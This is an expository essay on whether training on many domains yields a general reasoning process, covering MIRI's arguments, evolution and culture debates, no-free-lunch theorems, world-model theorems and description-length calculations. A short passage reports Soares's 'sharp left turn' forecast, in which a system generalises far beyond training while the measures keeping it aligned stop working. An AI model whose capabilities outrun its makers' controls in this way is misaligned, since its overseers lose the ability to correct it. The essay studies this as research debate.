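# Shared Structure of the World and the Emergence of General Problem-Solving from Diverse Training

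## The argument and where it came from

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program sets the weights by gradient descent. It runs the network on a batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but not the method the finished network uses to get its answers, and for most tasks more than one method would score well.

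That freedom becomes interesting when the examples come from many domains, such as chemistry, chess and contract law. The network might learn a general reasoning process, a single procedure that it applies to problems from all these domains. Or it might learn a bundle of heuristics, many special rules that each work on a narrow range of inputs, with no common procedure. It could also learn a hybrid, in which a general procedure uses many special rules and stored facts.

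Some researchers expect networks to learn some kind of general process, mostly because of how the world is structured. Rules of inference, cause and effect, and physical law hold in every field. They therefore think that one reusable way of reasoning is a simpler solution than a separate set of tricks for each field, and that training on enough fields will tend to produce it.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, has given three everyday illustrations. If a machine can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers, it can probably multiply three-digit numbers, because one multiplication technique is easier to build than two unrelated ones. Teaching someone to find their way around physical spaces in general is easier than teaching them to find their way around everything except parking garages. And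 it would be odd to produce an excellent physicist who couldn't learn any chemistry, no matter how many chemistry textbooks and experiments they were given.

Multiplication is the clearest of these cases. Long multiplication is the same procedure at every length, so anyone who has learned it for two-digit and four-digit numbers can also use it for three-digit numbers. A memorised table of products of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries and would contain no products of three-digit numbers. Physics and chemistry overlap more loosely. A physicist has useful habits, such as forming hypotheses, judging which experiments are worth running and noticing anomalies, but still has to learn the chemistry. So the multiplication example concerns doing an untrained task straight away, while the physicist example concerns learning a new field quickly. Much of the dispute about human evolution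 comes from confusing the two.

### The argument in five steps

The people who hold this view have mostly stated it in passing, on the way to conclusions about danger. Assembled from their remarks, it goes like this:

1. Different domains share structure.
2. One procedure that uses this structure has a shorter description than many special procedures, one or more for each domain. (Description length is the number of bits needed to write a solution down in a fixed language.)
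3. Training favours the shorter description among solutions that fit the examples about equally well. This tendency goes by the name of simplicity bias.
4. The training distribution, the range of examples the system learns from, is varied enough for the difference in length to matter.
5. Therefore training produces a general reasoning process, which also works in domains that were absent from training.

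The best-known source is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In point 22, he asserts that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists "and not just a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions". He adds that this core relates generically to "low-entropy high-structure environments". Entropy here loosely means disorder, so such an environment is full of regularities that a mind can pick up and reuse. The passage contains both steps 1 and 2, but Yudkowsky asserts them without deriving them.

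Point 21 comes nearest to step 3. Yudkowsky writes that questions such as what the environment is like, and how to find out, have something like a single answer, and that a simple training process will push a system towards it. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the error, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. It corrects a faulty way of forming beliefs by the same route. He calls this "reality hits back". But a bundle of heuristics that predicts correctly on every training example also produces no error, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. Point 21 explains why training should yield accurate predictions, but the argument still depends on a preference for simplicity to get from there to one compact method.

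Nate Soares, also of MIRI, put more weight on the variety of training. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, Soares (2022) claims that many different training scenarios convey the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this to arithmetic, in which a few laws account for endless particular facts about what happens when four people pool their bags of apples and two people divide them up. He describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well", a basin into which systems slide from many different starting points. If so, the details of the training tasks should matter rather little, provided there are enough tasks.

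Victoria Krakovna and colleagues tried to make Soares's picture more concrete by proposing a mechanism for the change. In their account, training finds a general meta-learning algorithm, a procedure for learning new tasks, which replaces the system's earlier domain-specific heuristics and greatly speeds up its learning. Because the heuristics come first, finding a network that looks like a bundle of them halfway through training would not refute this account.

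*General intelligence*, an undated entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, discusses the same idea at greater length and pays more attention to its limits. It gives the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about brains and thinks a ship's captain and a smith do entirely different work. Someone who has heard of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, might notice that both jobs depend on correcting one's movements in real time. The entry concludes that people tend to underestimate what different tasks have in common because they can see the surface differences but not the shared mental work. It also describes two extreme cases. It would be hard to build a system that could drive blue cars but not red ones, because the underlying problems are nearly identical, while playing tic-tac-toe plainly doesn't require a mind that can do everything a human does.

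The entry includes a counterexample that weakens the claim about underestimation. Some people had seriously predicted that superhuman Go play would require general AI, but a specialised program achieved it. Those forecasters overestimated how much Go had in common with other tasks. Intuition about how similar two tasks are can be wrong in either direction, so the similarity has to be measured case by case.

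### How strong is the conclusion?

Step 5 can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides slip between them.

On the mildest reading, some of a trained system's circuits, the components that carry out identifiable computations, will serve many domains, much as the cerebellum serves both the smith and the captain. The system could still have many special rules on top of these shared circuits. The Arbital entry claims little more than this. It describes the difference between humans and chimpanzees as *some set* of new algorithms, improved old ones and extra brain tissue, and nobody knows how many items the set contains.

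A shared method is a stronger claim. It means that the system applies one overall method everywhere, for instance modelling the situation, predicting what each action would lead to, and picking one. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Is "General Intelligence" a Meaningful Concept?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice, new in town, memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic, and could even start designing streets for another town. Most of the argument's defenders mean something like Beth's map, and either a general reasoning process or a hybrid would satisfy them.

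The strongest claim is that general problem-solving has a single core, which a mind either has or lacks. Thane Ruthenis defends it in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), though he says he does not speak for Yudkowsky or Soares. He offers two analogies. The first is that a computing system either is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, or is not. The second is that a few reasonable requirements on inference are enough to single out the laws of probability, which suggests that the structure of reality may leave only one way to do certain things. Neither analogy supports the claim much. A universal computer with no software solves no problems, so Turing-completeness doesn't explain how a system becomes good at chemistry. The laws of probability constrain what a sound conclusion looks like but leave open how to reach it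 in limited time, which is where special rules are useful.

In their own supplement, however, Yudkowsky and Soares write that generality "admits of degrees", and they concede that no mature formal theory of it exists. In *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, they deny that the passage from memorised policies to modelling and planning is all-or-nothing. They argue that if flexibility were useful only at the human level, mice would have saved energy by keeping spider-sized brains. One of their examples of increasing generality is that a variant of the first successful Go algorithm went on to break records at chess, and that the same algorithm did very well at Atari video games. But only the training recipe carried over between games. DeepMind, the company behind these programs, trained a fresh network for each game, and the network that had mastered Go could not play chess.

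All three readings are separate from a more dramatic forecast that usually accompanies them. Soares predicts a stage in AI development, which he named the "sharp left turn", when a system begins to work very well in domains far beyond its training while the measures that had kept it aligned (acting on the goals its makers intended) stop working. Most of the debate about a general core of reasoning has been part of the debate about this prediction.

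The five steps are not enough to establish the prediction. A general process could take over from special rules gradually, so Krakovna and colleagues list sudden generalisation, and generalisation in all domains at once, as optional additions. Even Ruthenis allows for a delay between the core forming and its effects becoming visible. For the claim about alignment, Soares and Yudkowsky rely on a further premise, that reality corrects false beliefs but does not correct unwanted goals in the same way. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that draws systems in, but leaves what they aim for as a free parameter. Someone can accept either this premise or the argument about shared structure while rejecting the other.

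### Brains that never evolved for rocketry

The originators' main evidence is the human species. People reached the Moon with brains that natural selection had shaped for foraging and for dealing with one another. As Soares remarks, this did not first require generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. *The Basic Reasons I Expect AGI Ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) defines general intelligence as whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with "literally zero selection pressure" for either. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large, yet they learn better in a huge range of domains at the same time. An improvement in something the domains have in common could explain this far more plausibly than a separate adaptation for each one.

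This is hard to fault as proof that such a mind is possible. The disagreement is about what produced the breadth and whether anything similar should happen in a neural network.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, attributes the breadth of human abilities to culture. He argues that other animals pass information to the next generation only through their genes, while humans also pass on some of what they have learned. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in ten thousand of that learning survives into the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope concludes that human breadth came from centuries of widening and improving the "training data" available to each new learner, partly through science,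 rather than from a small change to the architecture of the brain.

The chronology gives him some support. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing about 6,000, so for about 96% of its existence the species had brains much like today's but neither farmed nor wrote. The engineers who built the Moon rockets had also spent years studying and building rockets.

Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We Don't Understand What Happened with Culture Enough*, doubts that the history is so clear. Animals have many ways of passing things to their offspring besides genes, from parental teaching to beaver dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex fire both when the animal performs a hand action and when it watches another do so, which looks like ample machinery for learning by imitation. If animals could already pass things on without genes, that ability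 alone cannot be what set humans apart. Kulveit adds that some ten thousand generations of evolution under the influence of culture have hidden the original cause. Modern humans are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but that may be a result of the change, just as a chihuahua's harmlessness is a result of domestication and does little to explain why domestication began.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but disagrees with his account of progress. According to Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, progress has three ingredients: people generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on them without any fixed limit. He objects that Pope explains only the transmission. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with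 no new data from outside. Byrnes maintains that the full cycle works in "any possible orderly universe", and that the same scientific method worked for seventeenth-century physics and works for biotechnology now.

Culture explains where an engineer's knowledge of rocketry came from, but not why one sort of brain can learn rocketry, contract law and chess from books and teachers, or why one sort of inquiry keeps producing new books in all three. Shared structure is therefore still relevant. Pope's objection does weaken step 5 as the originators tend to use it. The humans who reached the Moon had trained for it at length, so their example is good evidence for a general capacity to *learn* but much weaker evidence for competence in a field nobody has studied. Bensinger's example of the physicist holds up better against this objection than his example of the multiplying machine.

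A related objection concerns what evolution was selecting for. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the Takeoffs Debate*, attributes it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers pursue such abilities from the start, so they should make these improvements as they go. A commenter on Ngo's post replied that such simple changes almost certainly existed, and that the open question is whether developers would overlook them. The objection is about how suddenly abilities improve, and it lends considerable support to the idea that they are general, since it relies on a few simple changes having improved a whole range of abilities together.

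Another objection is that one species is only one data point. Yudkowsky anticipates it, answering that humans are the only observed case in which an outer process of optimisation produced a general intelligence, and that sceptics who prefer other data points prefer cases where this never happened. But those cases are evidence about how *often* it happens. Natural selection has worked on millions of lineages in the same orderly world, and one of them built rockets. Anyone who asks the question must belong to that lineage, so its existence is weak evidence about the odds. The originators' best reply is the one about spiders and mice, that flexible learning has increased by degrees in many animals and humans are only the far end of the range. That reply fits a shared method much better than it fits a single core.

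The last objection is that natural selection and gradient descent are different processes. Pope compares inferring from evolution to AI with a carmaker fearing that its cars will explode because a rival's did, when the rival had used landmines as hubcaps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since a critic can always find a mechanism that differs. A commenter on the response counters that we can learn nothing from a resemblance between cases whose causes are entirely distinct. The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular step of the argument than in general, by asking whether the difference between the two processes affects that step.

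It does for step 3, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, they point out that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about three billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and build an entire brain from it. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Tighter limits on space create stronger pressure toward compact, reusable solutions. Natural selection, they write, "favors simple solutions much more sharply than does gradient descent", though they think gradient descent keeps some bias of the same kind.

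They even offer what they call a wild guess about the result. Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 sequential steps for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and they suspect that it was largely an enormous collection of fairly shallow, heavily overlapping memorised patterns, with some deeper structure. They limit the guess to the models of 2024 and note that those of 2025 already seemed less shallow. Two of the argument's originators therefore suspected that the 2024 models were closer to a bundle of heuristics than to the general process their argument predicts.

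## What different domains have in common

The argument depends heavily on its first step, that different domains share structure, because in a world without such structure nothing could generalise, whatever its design or training. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning method beats any other on unseen examples if we average over all possible problems and count each one equally. The next year he and William Macready proved the equivalent for search, the task of finding a good solution among many candidates. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

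### Why generality needs a structured world

A small example with three inputs, A, B and C, shows how the theorems work. Each input has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to label them, and each is a possible problem. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C.

Suppose A and B are both 1. Two of the eight labellings fit, one with C as 1 and one with C as 0. A learner that continues the pattern guesses 1, which is right for the first labelling and wrong for the second. A contrary learner guesses 0 and gets the opposite results, so both average one half. The same holds for the other three pairs of labels A and B could have, so every learner gets C right in four of the eight labellings.

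*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we know that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0, so counting them gives no reason to favor 0, the answer most people would guess. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because the same counting applies to whole series of problems. If the first living creatures had computed functions drawn at random, with every possible function equally likely, the survivors of three days of selection would have done no better than chance on the fourth day.

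Generality therefore depends on some problems being much more likely than others. As *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, any claim of general learning assumes a structured distribution of tasks, even if the distribution is unstated.

Real problems aren't an even sample of all possible ones, and Wolpert never claimed they were. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) warns that this alone doesn't tell anyone which method to use, because a method's success depends on how well it fits the particular problems it is used on. He imagines a scientist who tests several learning methods on held-out data and then adopts the *worst* one. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who adopts the best. Scientists don't choose methods this way, but the justification for choosing the best one has to come from facts about the world,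 since the mathematics doesn't provide it.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose that real data are highly compressible across different domains. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible data are close to incompressible. A random string has at most about a two-in-a-million chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, even counting the size of the network and the decoding software.

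However, two sets of data can compress well for unrelated reasons, as a list of prime numbers and a recording of a drum do. An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues is more relevant to whether domains share structure. They took tables from fields such as online advertising and airline delays, rearranged each row as a small picture, and trained image-recognition networks on these pictures. The networks predicted well, although the pictures had no meaningful spatial layout. A preference for simple functions accounted for nearly all of this success.

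That is good evidence that one *learner* suits many domains. But each table had its own network, so only the training recipe carried over, as with the Go and chess programs. Training in one domain can help a system in another only if the two domains share something it can learn.

### Logic, causes, physics and parts

Logic and arithmetic are the most widely shared structure. A chemist reasons that an acid would have turned the litmus paper red, but the paper stayed blue, so the liquid is not an acid. A lawyer uses the same form of inference to show that a letter was not an acceptance. Anyone who has mastered the form can check such arguments in both fields.

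But logic also held in all eight labellings above, so it didn't help anyone guess C. It rules out contradictions but doesn't determine which of the remaining possibilities is true, or which of the countless valid inferences is worth making. A system that reasoned flawlessly but knew nothing about the world would still predict every new observation no better than chance.

Causality does more to narrow the possibilities. A causal model predicts what would happen after an intervention, a change that someone imposes from outside. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause any. The model also specifies each variable's direct causes. Describing 20 yes-or-no variables takes 1,048,575 probabilities if they can depend on one another in any way. If each variable has at most three direct causes, 160 are enough, because each variable needs at most eight, one for each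 combination of its causes' values.

Causal mechanisms are also reusable. Changing one usually leaves the others intact, so a model needs correcting in only one place. For the same reason, a learner needs examples of how each mechanism behaves, but not of every combination of circumstances. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes this argument about world models, which are internal representations that a system can use to predict how its surroundings will change. But the models in its tests struggled when a new goal recombined familiar states and actions, so a system won't necessarily learn to take advantage of reusable mechanisms.

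Physics is even more restrictive. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that a few common features of physical laws explain why neural networks of modest size can handle problems with astronomically many possible inputs. Suppose the energy of a system depends on the settings of 100 switches, each on or off. If it can depend on them in any way at all, describing the relationship takes 2 to the power of 100 numbers, or about 1 followed by 30 zeros.

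Physical laws, however, tend to combine only a few quantities at a time. If only single switches and pairs of switches matter, 5,051 numbers are enough to describe the law. If each switch interacts only with its neighbours, which physicists call locality, the total falls to 200. If the law is also the same everywhere along the row, a form of symmetry, it falls to three.

Networks may or may not learn physical laws in practice, but the potential savings are enormous. These savings vary by field. The text of a contract, for example, is far less local than a row of switches, because a definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a clause on page 90.

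In 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, identified a looser pattern that does appear in such fields. He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. The temperature within a room evens out in hours, but differences between rooms last for days. We can therefore predict temperatures in one room over the next hour while ignoring the other rooms, and predict temperatures across the building over the next week using only each room's average.

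Simon saw the same arrangement in living cells and business firms. A long contract has it too, since most clauses can be read with only a few others in mind. This arrangement lets a problem-solver work on one part at a time and pass only a summary to the next. But *Odds Law* (2026) points out that splitting problems up gives no advantage on average over all possible families of problems. It helps only when the split matches how the problem is put together. Simon himself suspected that we may not understand complex systems that can't be divided this way, a selection effect that would make the world look more orderly than it is.

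### From shared structure to a shared method

The discussion so far describes the world, but the argument also needs a way of solving problems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the most explicit link between the two. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. Such a process can't work by listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones, because there are far too many. It needs heuristics to choose where to look first, but heuristics are usually specialised, so the argument must explain where a general process would get them.

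Problem relaxation is one method that different domains share. The solver ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, the natural constraints to ignore are the walls, and the distance to the exit is then easy to calculate.

Suppose a program is exploring a maze on squared paper and has two unfinished routes. The first has covered 6 squares and ends 4 squares from the exit if we ignore the walls, so the complete route needs at least 10. The second has covered 3 squares and ends 9 away, so it needs at least 12. The program extends the first. If a wall then forces a detour that raises its minimum to 14, the program switches to the second. Removing walls cannot make a route longer, so these minimums are never too high. The program can safely stop once it has a complete route no longer than the minimum for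 every unfinished one.

People seem to plan errands in a similar way. A trip to the grocery store has to fit into their schedule, use no more fuel than the car has, and get the frozen food home before it melts. A busy person first looks only at the calendar to find a free hour, then picks the store nearest to where they will be, and finally thinks about keeping the frozen food cold.

Wentworth's main observation is that such heuristics depend heavily on the environment but much less on the goal. Someone short of time can start with the calendar whether they are planning a dentist's appointment or a holiday. Constraints such as money, travel speed and the law stay the same when the goal changes, so heuristics based on them remain useful. But distance on the map, which helps with almost any road trip, is useless for moderating an online debate, where the solver has to relax a different problem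 to get a different heuristic. The method of making heuristics carries over between the two, so a mind that worked this way would combine a general method with heuristics specific to each environment.

Automated planning programs show that the idea works within limits. Around 2000, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel built a planner called FF, which read a formal description of the available actions and simplified the problem by ignoring the ways one action can undo another. The same code could plan deliveries, stack blocks and run lifts. But people wrote the description for each domain, and so decided what counted as an object, an action or a constraint. In chemistry or law, writing a good description is often most of the work.

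### What a general agent must know

A planner can relax a problem's constraints only if it knows them, so a general planner must know something about how its surroundings behave. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved versions of this claim that hold for any agent, however it plans.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a payoff. They assumed that different environments call for different decisions, and that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. Their strongest assumption is that the agent makes good decisions after every local intervention on the environment, and after every random mixture of these interventions, provided someone tells it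 what has changed. A local intervention sets or shifts one variable without reference to the others.

They proved that, for almost all such environments, an optimal agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole network of causes behind the payoff, including causes the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstruction is slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

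The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose treating a patient is better than not treating them after one intervention and worse after another. We apply the first intervention with probability *q* and the second otherwise, and gradually raise *q*. If a perfect agent starts treating when *q* reaches 0.25, the gain from treating after the first intervention must be three times the loss from treating after the second. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the entire network.

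Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Here the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then yield an estimate whose error is at most

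√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Longer plans require more accurate knowledge. For example, with *P* at one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001.

The estimate again comes from either-or choices. We could offer a robot a choice between two goals, that a stiff door opens at most 60 times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than 60 times. The robot has to commit to one with its first action. If we repeat the offer with thresholds other than 60, a competent robot switches goals close to the true rate at which the door opens. The requirement doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though we can learn nothing about these probabilities from its behaviour.

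Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the causal theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, which is more realistic than competence at every goal. Imperfect agents without memory cannot meet the stricter requirement if goals can be long enough, because Lu, Wu and colleagues proved in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that such an agent will fall below any fixed standard on some goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time.

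These theorems are the best formal support for the idea that general competence requires knowledge of shared structure, but they don't establish a general reasoning process.

The theorems describe the information in an agent's behaviour, but not the computation that produces it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy them. An outsider could extract a world model from the table, although the table itself never predicts or plans anything. Richens and colleagues state this limit. Cifuentes describes an even odder case, in which an optimal agent makes one considered choice at the start and then moves at random.

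The theorems also don't require different parts of the model to have anything in common. The environment in the 2025 experiments had 20 states and 5 actions, which makes 2,000 probabilities, and the agent could have learned each one separately. What an agent must know depends on its tasks. Nayebi shows that if the tests fall into separate blocks, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block, but no such theorem can show that it must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

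Finally, the theorems assume an agent that is already general, whereas the argument about shared structure has to explain how training would produce one. The theorems do show that a bundle of heuristics that succeeds at many long goals must contain knowledge of how the environment works somewhere among its rules.

### Common laws without common methods

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that chemistry, law and chess have much in common as *problems*. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that being able to reduce everything to simple fundamental laws doesn't mean we can reconstruct the universe from them. Even in chemistry, the most favourable case for reduction, the calculation soon becomes hopeless. An exact quantum description of 100 interacting particles with two states each takes 2^100 numbers, as many as the unrestricted row of switches. Chemists rely on concepts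 such as bonds, acids and functional groups instead. Lawyers need offer, acceptance and breach, which don't appear in the equations of physics, and chess would be the same game in a universe with different physical laws.

In a 1973 study of expertise, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess masters who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could reconstruct it far better than beginners could. The masters lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random, which means much of what they had learned was specific to chess.

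Different domains use different concepts, but the way of finding them may be the same. In a gas, the details of individual molecules soon become useless for prediction, and a few totals, such as energy and volume, carry nearly all the information that remains. A lawyer has no use for those totals, but in both fields it makes sense to look for parts that interact weakly and for summaries that contain enough information about each part. Relaxation, which means solving an easier version of a problem first, also works across fields. A chess player asks where a knight should go if the opponent never moved. A chemist plans a synthesis as though every reaction gave a full yield. A lawyer assumes that a contract is valid, works out who broke it, and then returns to its validity.

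This reply preserves the claim that different domains share a method, but the method is more limited than the argument's defenders sometimes suggest. Knowing *which* constraint to ignore takes experience of the field. A beginner given only the general advice will relax the wrong one, and may not even recognise what the constraints are. Learners can use the shared method to acquire specialised knowledge, but they still have to acquire it, just as a physicist still has to study chemistry.

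Some problems are also hard for every method. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalized to boards of any size, the time needed to determine the winner under perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. No general insight can remove that growth. Wentworth accepts this and requires only that general-purpose search handle a broad range of realistic problems. People make progress on hard problems by exploiting the peculiarities of the cases they care about. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, on which researchers have spent thousands of person-years. The resulting algorithms presumably work well because they suit the kinds of tour that interest those researchers. A general procedure would have to rediscover such special methods or store them.

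## Why one shared procedure can take fewer bits than many special ones

Step 2 of the argument is that a general procedure takes less space to store than the special methods it could replace. Whether this is true depends on how many domains can use the procedure and how much separate storage each domain still requires.

### Measuring solutions in bits

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, or K, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin defined it independently in the 1960s. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print it, and at eight bits per character that line takes about 350 bits. If the 10,000 bits come from tossing a coin, the shortest program is almost certainly one that lists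 them all.

Real data usually mix pattern with noise. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, therefore splits a description into two parts. If D is the data, the best hypothesis H is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number it takes to state the data with the hypothesis's help. Suppose someone drops a ball from 1,000 known heights and records each falling time in 10 bits, which makes 10,000 bits. If Newton's law takes 100 bits to state, and correcting its prediction takes 3 bits per drop, the law and the corrections together take 3,100. A curve that passed through every point would need no corrections, but stating the curve would take far more than 3,100 bits.

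The argument about shared structure is about ways of solving tasks, which can be measured in the same way. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The score matters because a program that gets 90% of the answers right may be far shorter than one that gets them all right.

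### What tasks have to share

Two tasks can share part of their solutions. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use a formula for the length of a joint description:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y) − I(x : y).

Here I(x : y) is the mutual information of x and y, the number of bits that the shortest description of x saves in describing y. The formula holds up to a constant that doesn't depend on x or y. Apart from that constant, describing two tasks together instead of separately saves as many bits as the tasks share. For example, a program for planning deliveries might take 6,000 bits and one for planning bus routes 5,000. If both contain the same 3,000-bit procedure for finding paths on a map, the two together take 8,000 bits.

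A long match between two things doesn't guarantee that describing them together saves many bits. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π. Someone who doesn't recognize the digits may think that one person copied the other. But a short program can print them, so the two texts share very little algorithmic information.

Sharing a component saves the most bits when the component is long and many fields use it. A rule of inference is short, so each field that reuses it saves only a few bits. For a system that learns from text, the most obvious long, common component is the language itself, since books on chemistry, law and chess all use the same grammar and most of the same vocabulary. Compression therefore favors sharing knowledge of language as well as methods of reasoning.

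Describing what two things have in common may also take more bits than it saves. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that, for this reason, two quantities can be statistically related even though knowing one does not help compress the other.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system has to handle N domains. A bundle of heuristics needs h bits for each domain, or Nh in total. A shared procedure costs G bits once, and each domain then needs s bits for its own concepts and facts, which makes G + Ns. The shared procedure is shorter when

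G + Ns < Nh, or equivalently N > G / (h − s),

provided that s is smaller than h. Otherwise the procedure never pays for itself.

Suppose G is 20,000 bits, h is 1,500 and s is 500. Before counting G, the shared procedure saves h − s = 1,000 bits per domain, so it breaks even at 20 domains. At 100 domains, the bundle takes 150,000 bits and the shared procedure takes 70,000, including G.

Those totals assume that the procedure is useful in all 100 domains. If it is useful in only 10, the procedure still takes 20,000 bits, the 10 domains that use it add 5,000, and special rules for the other 90 add 135,000. The total is then 160,000 bits, which is more than the bundle takes.

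| Domains that fit, out of 100 | Shared procedure, with special rules for the rest | Bundle alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| 20 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 50 | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| 100 | 70,000 | 150,000 |

Adding another 900 domains that don't fit the shared procedure would lengthen both solutions by 1.35 million bits and leave the difference between them unchanged. Training on more varied tasks therefore doesn't favor the shared procedure unless the tasks have structure in common.

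The result is also sensitive to s, the number of bits each domain still needs of its own with the procedure. If s is 1,400, the saving falls to 100 bits per domain and the break-even point rises to 200 domains.

The shortest solution also need not be a single procedure. Imagine that the 100 domains fall into ten families of ten, and that each family has its own 4,000-bit procedure, which cuts each of its domains from 1,500 bits to 900. Each family then takes 13,000 bits instead of 15,000, and the whole system takes 130,000. If nothing useful spans all the families, these ten partly general procedures are the shortest solution. That would support the mildest reading of the argument's conclusion, that some components serve many domains, but not the idea of a single core.

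### Why exceptions lead to hybrids

Most domains only partly fit a general rule. The past tense of English verbs is a small example. Suppose there are 4,000 verbs and each past form takes 30 bits to write down, so a complete list takes 120,000 bits. A rule that adds *-ed* might take 500 bits, but it gives the wrong form for perhaps 200 verbs, such as *go* and *bring*. Correcting each one takes 12 bits to identify the verb and 30 bits to write the right form. The rule and its 200 exceptions together take 8,900 bits.

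Some of the exceptions follow a pattern, as in *sing* and *sang*, *drink* and *drank*, *swim* and *swam*. A second rule for these might take 200 bits. The system would still have to list the verbs that follow it, since *bring* doesn't, but it would save the 30 bits for each past form. The second rule saves bits overall once it covers seven verbs, and at least nine English verbs follow it. For a pattern that only two or three verbs follow, storing the forms takes fewer bits.

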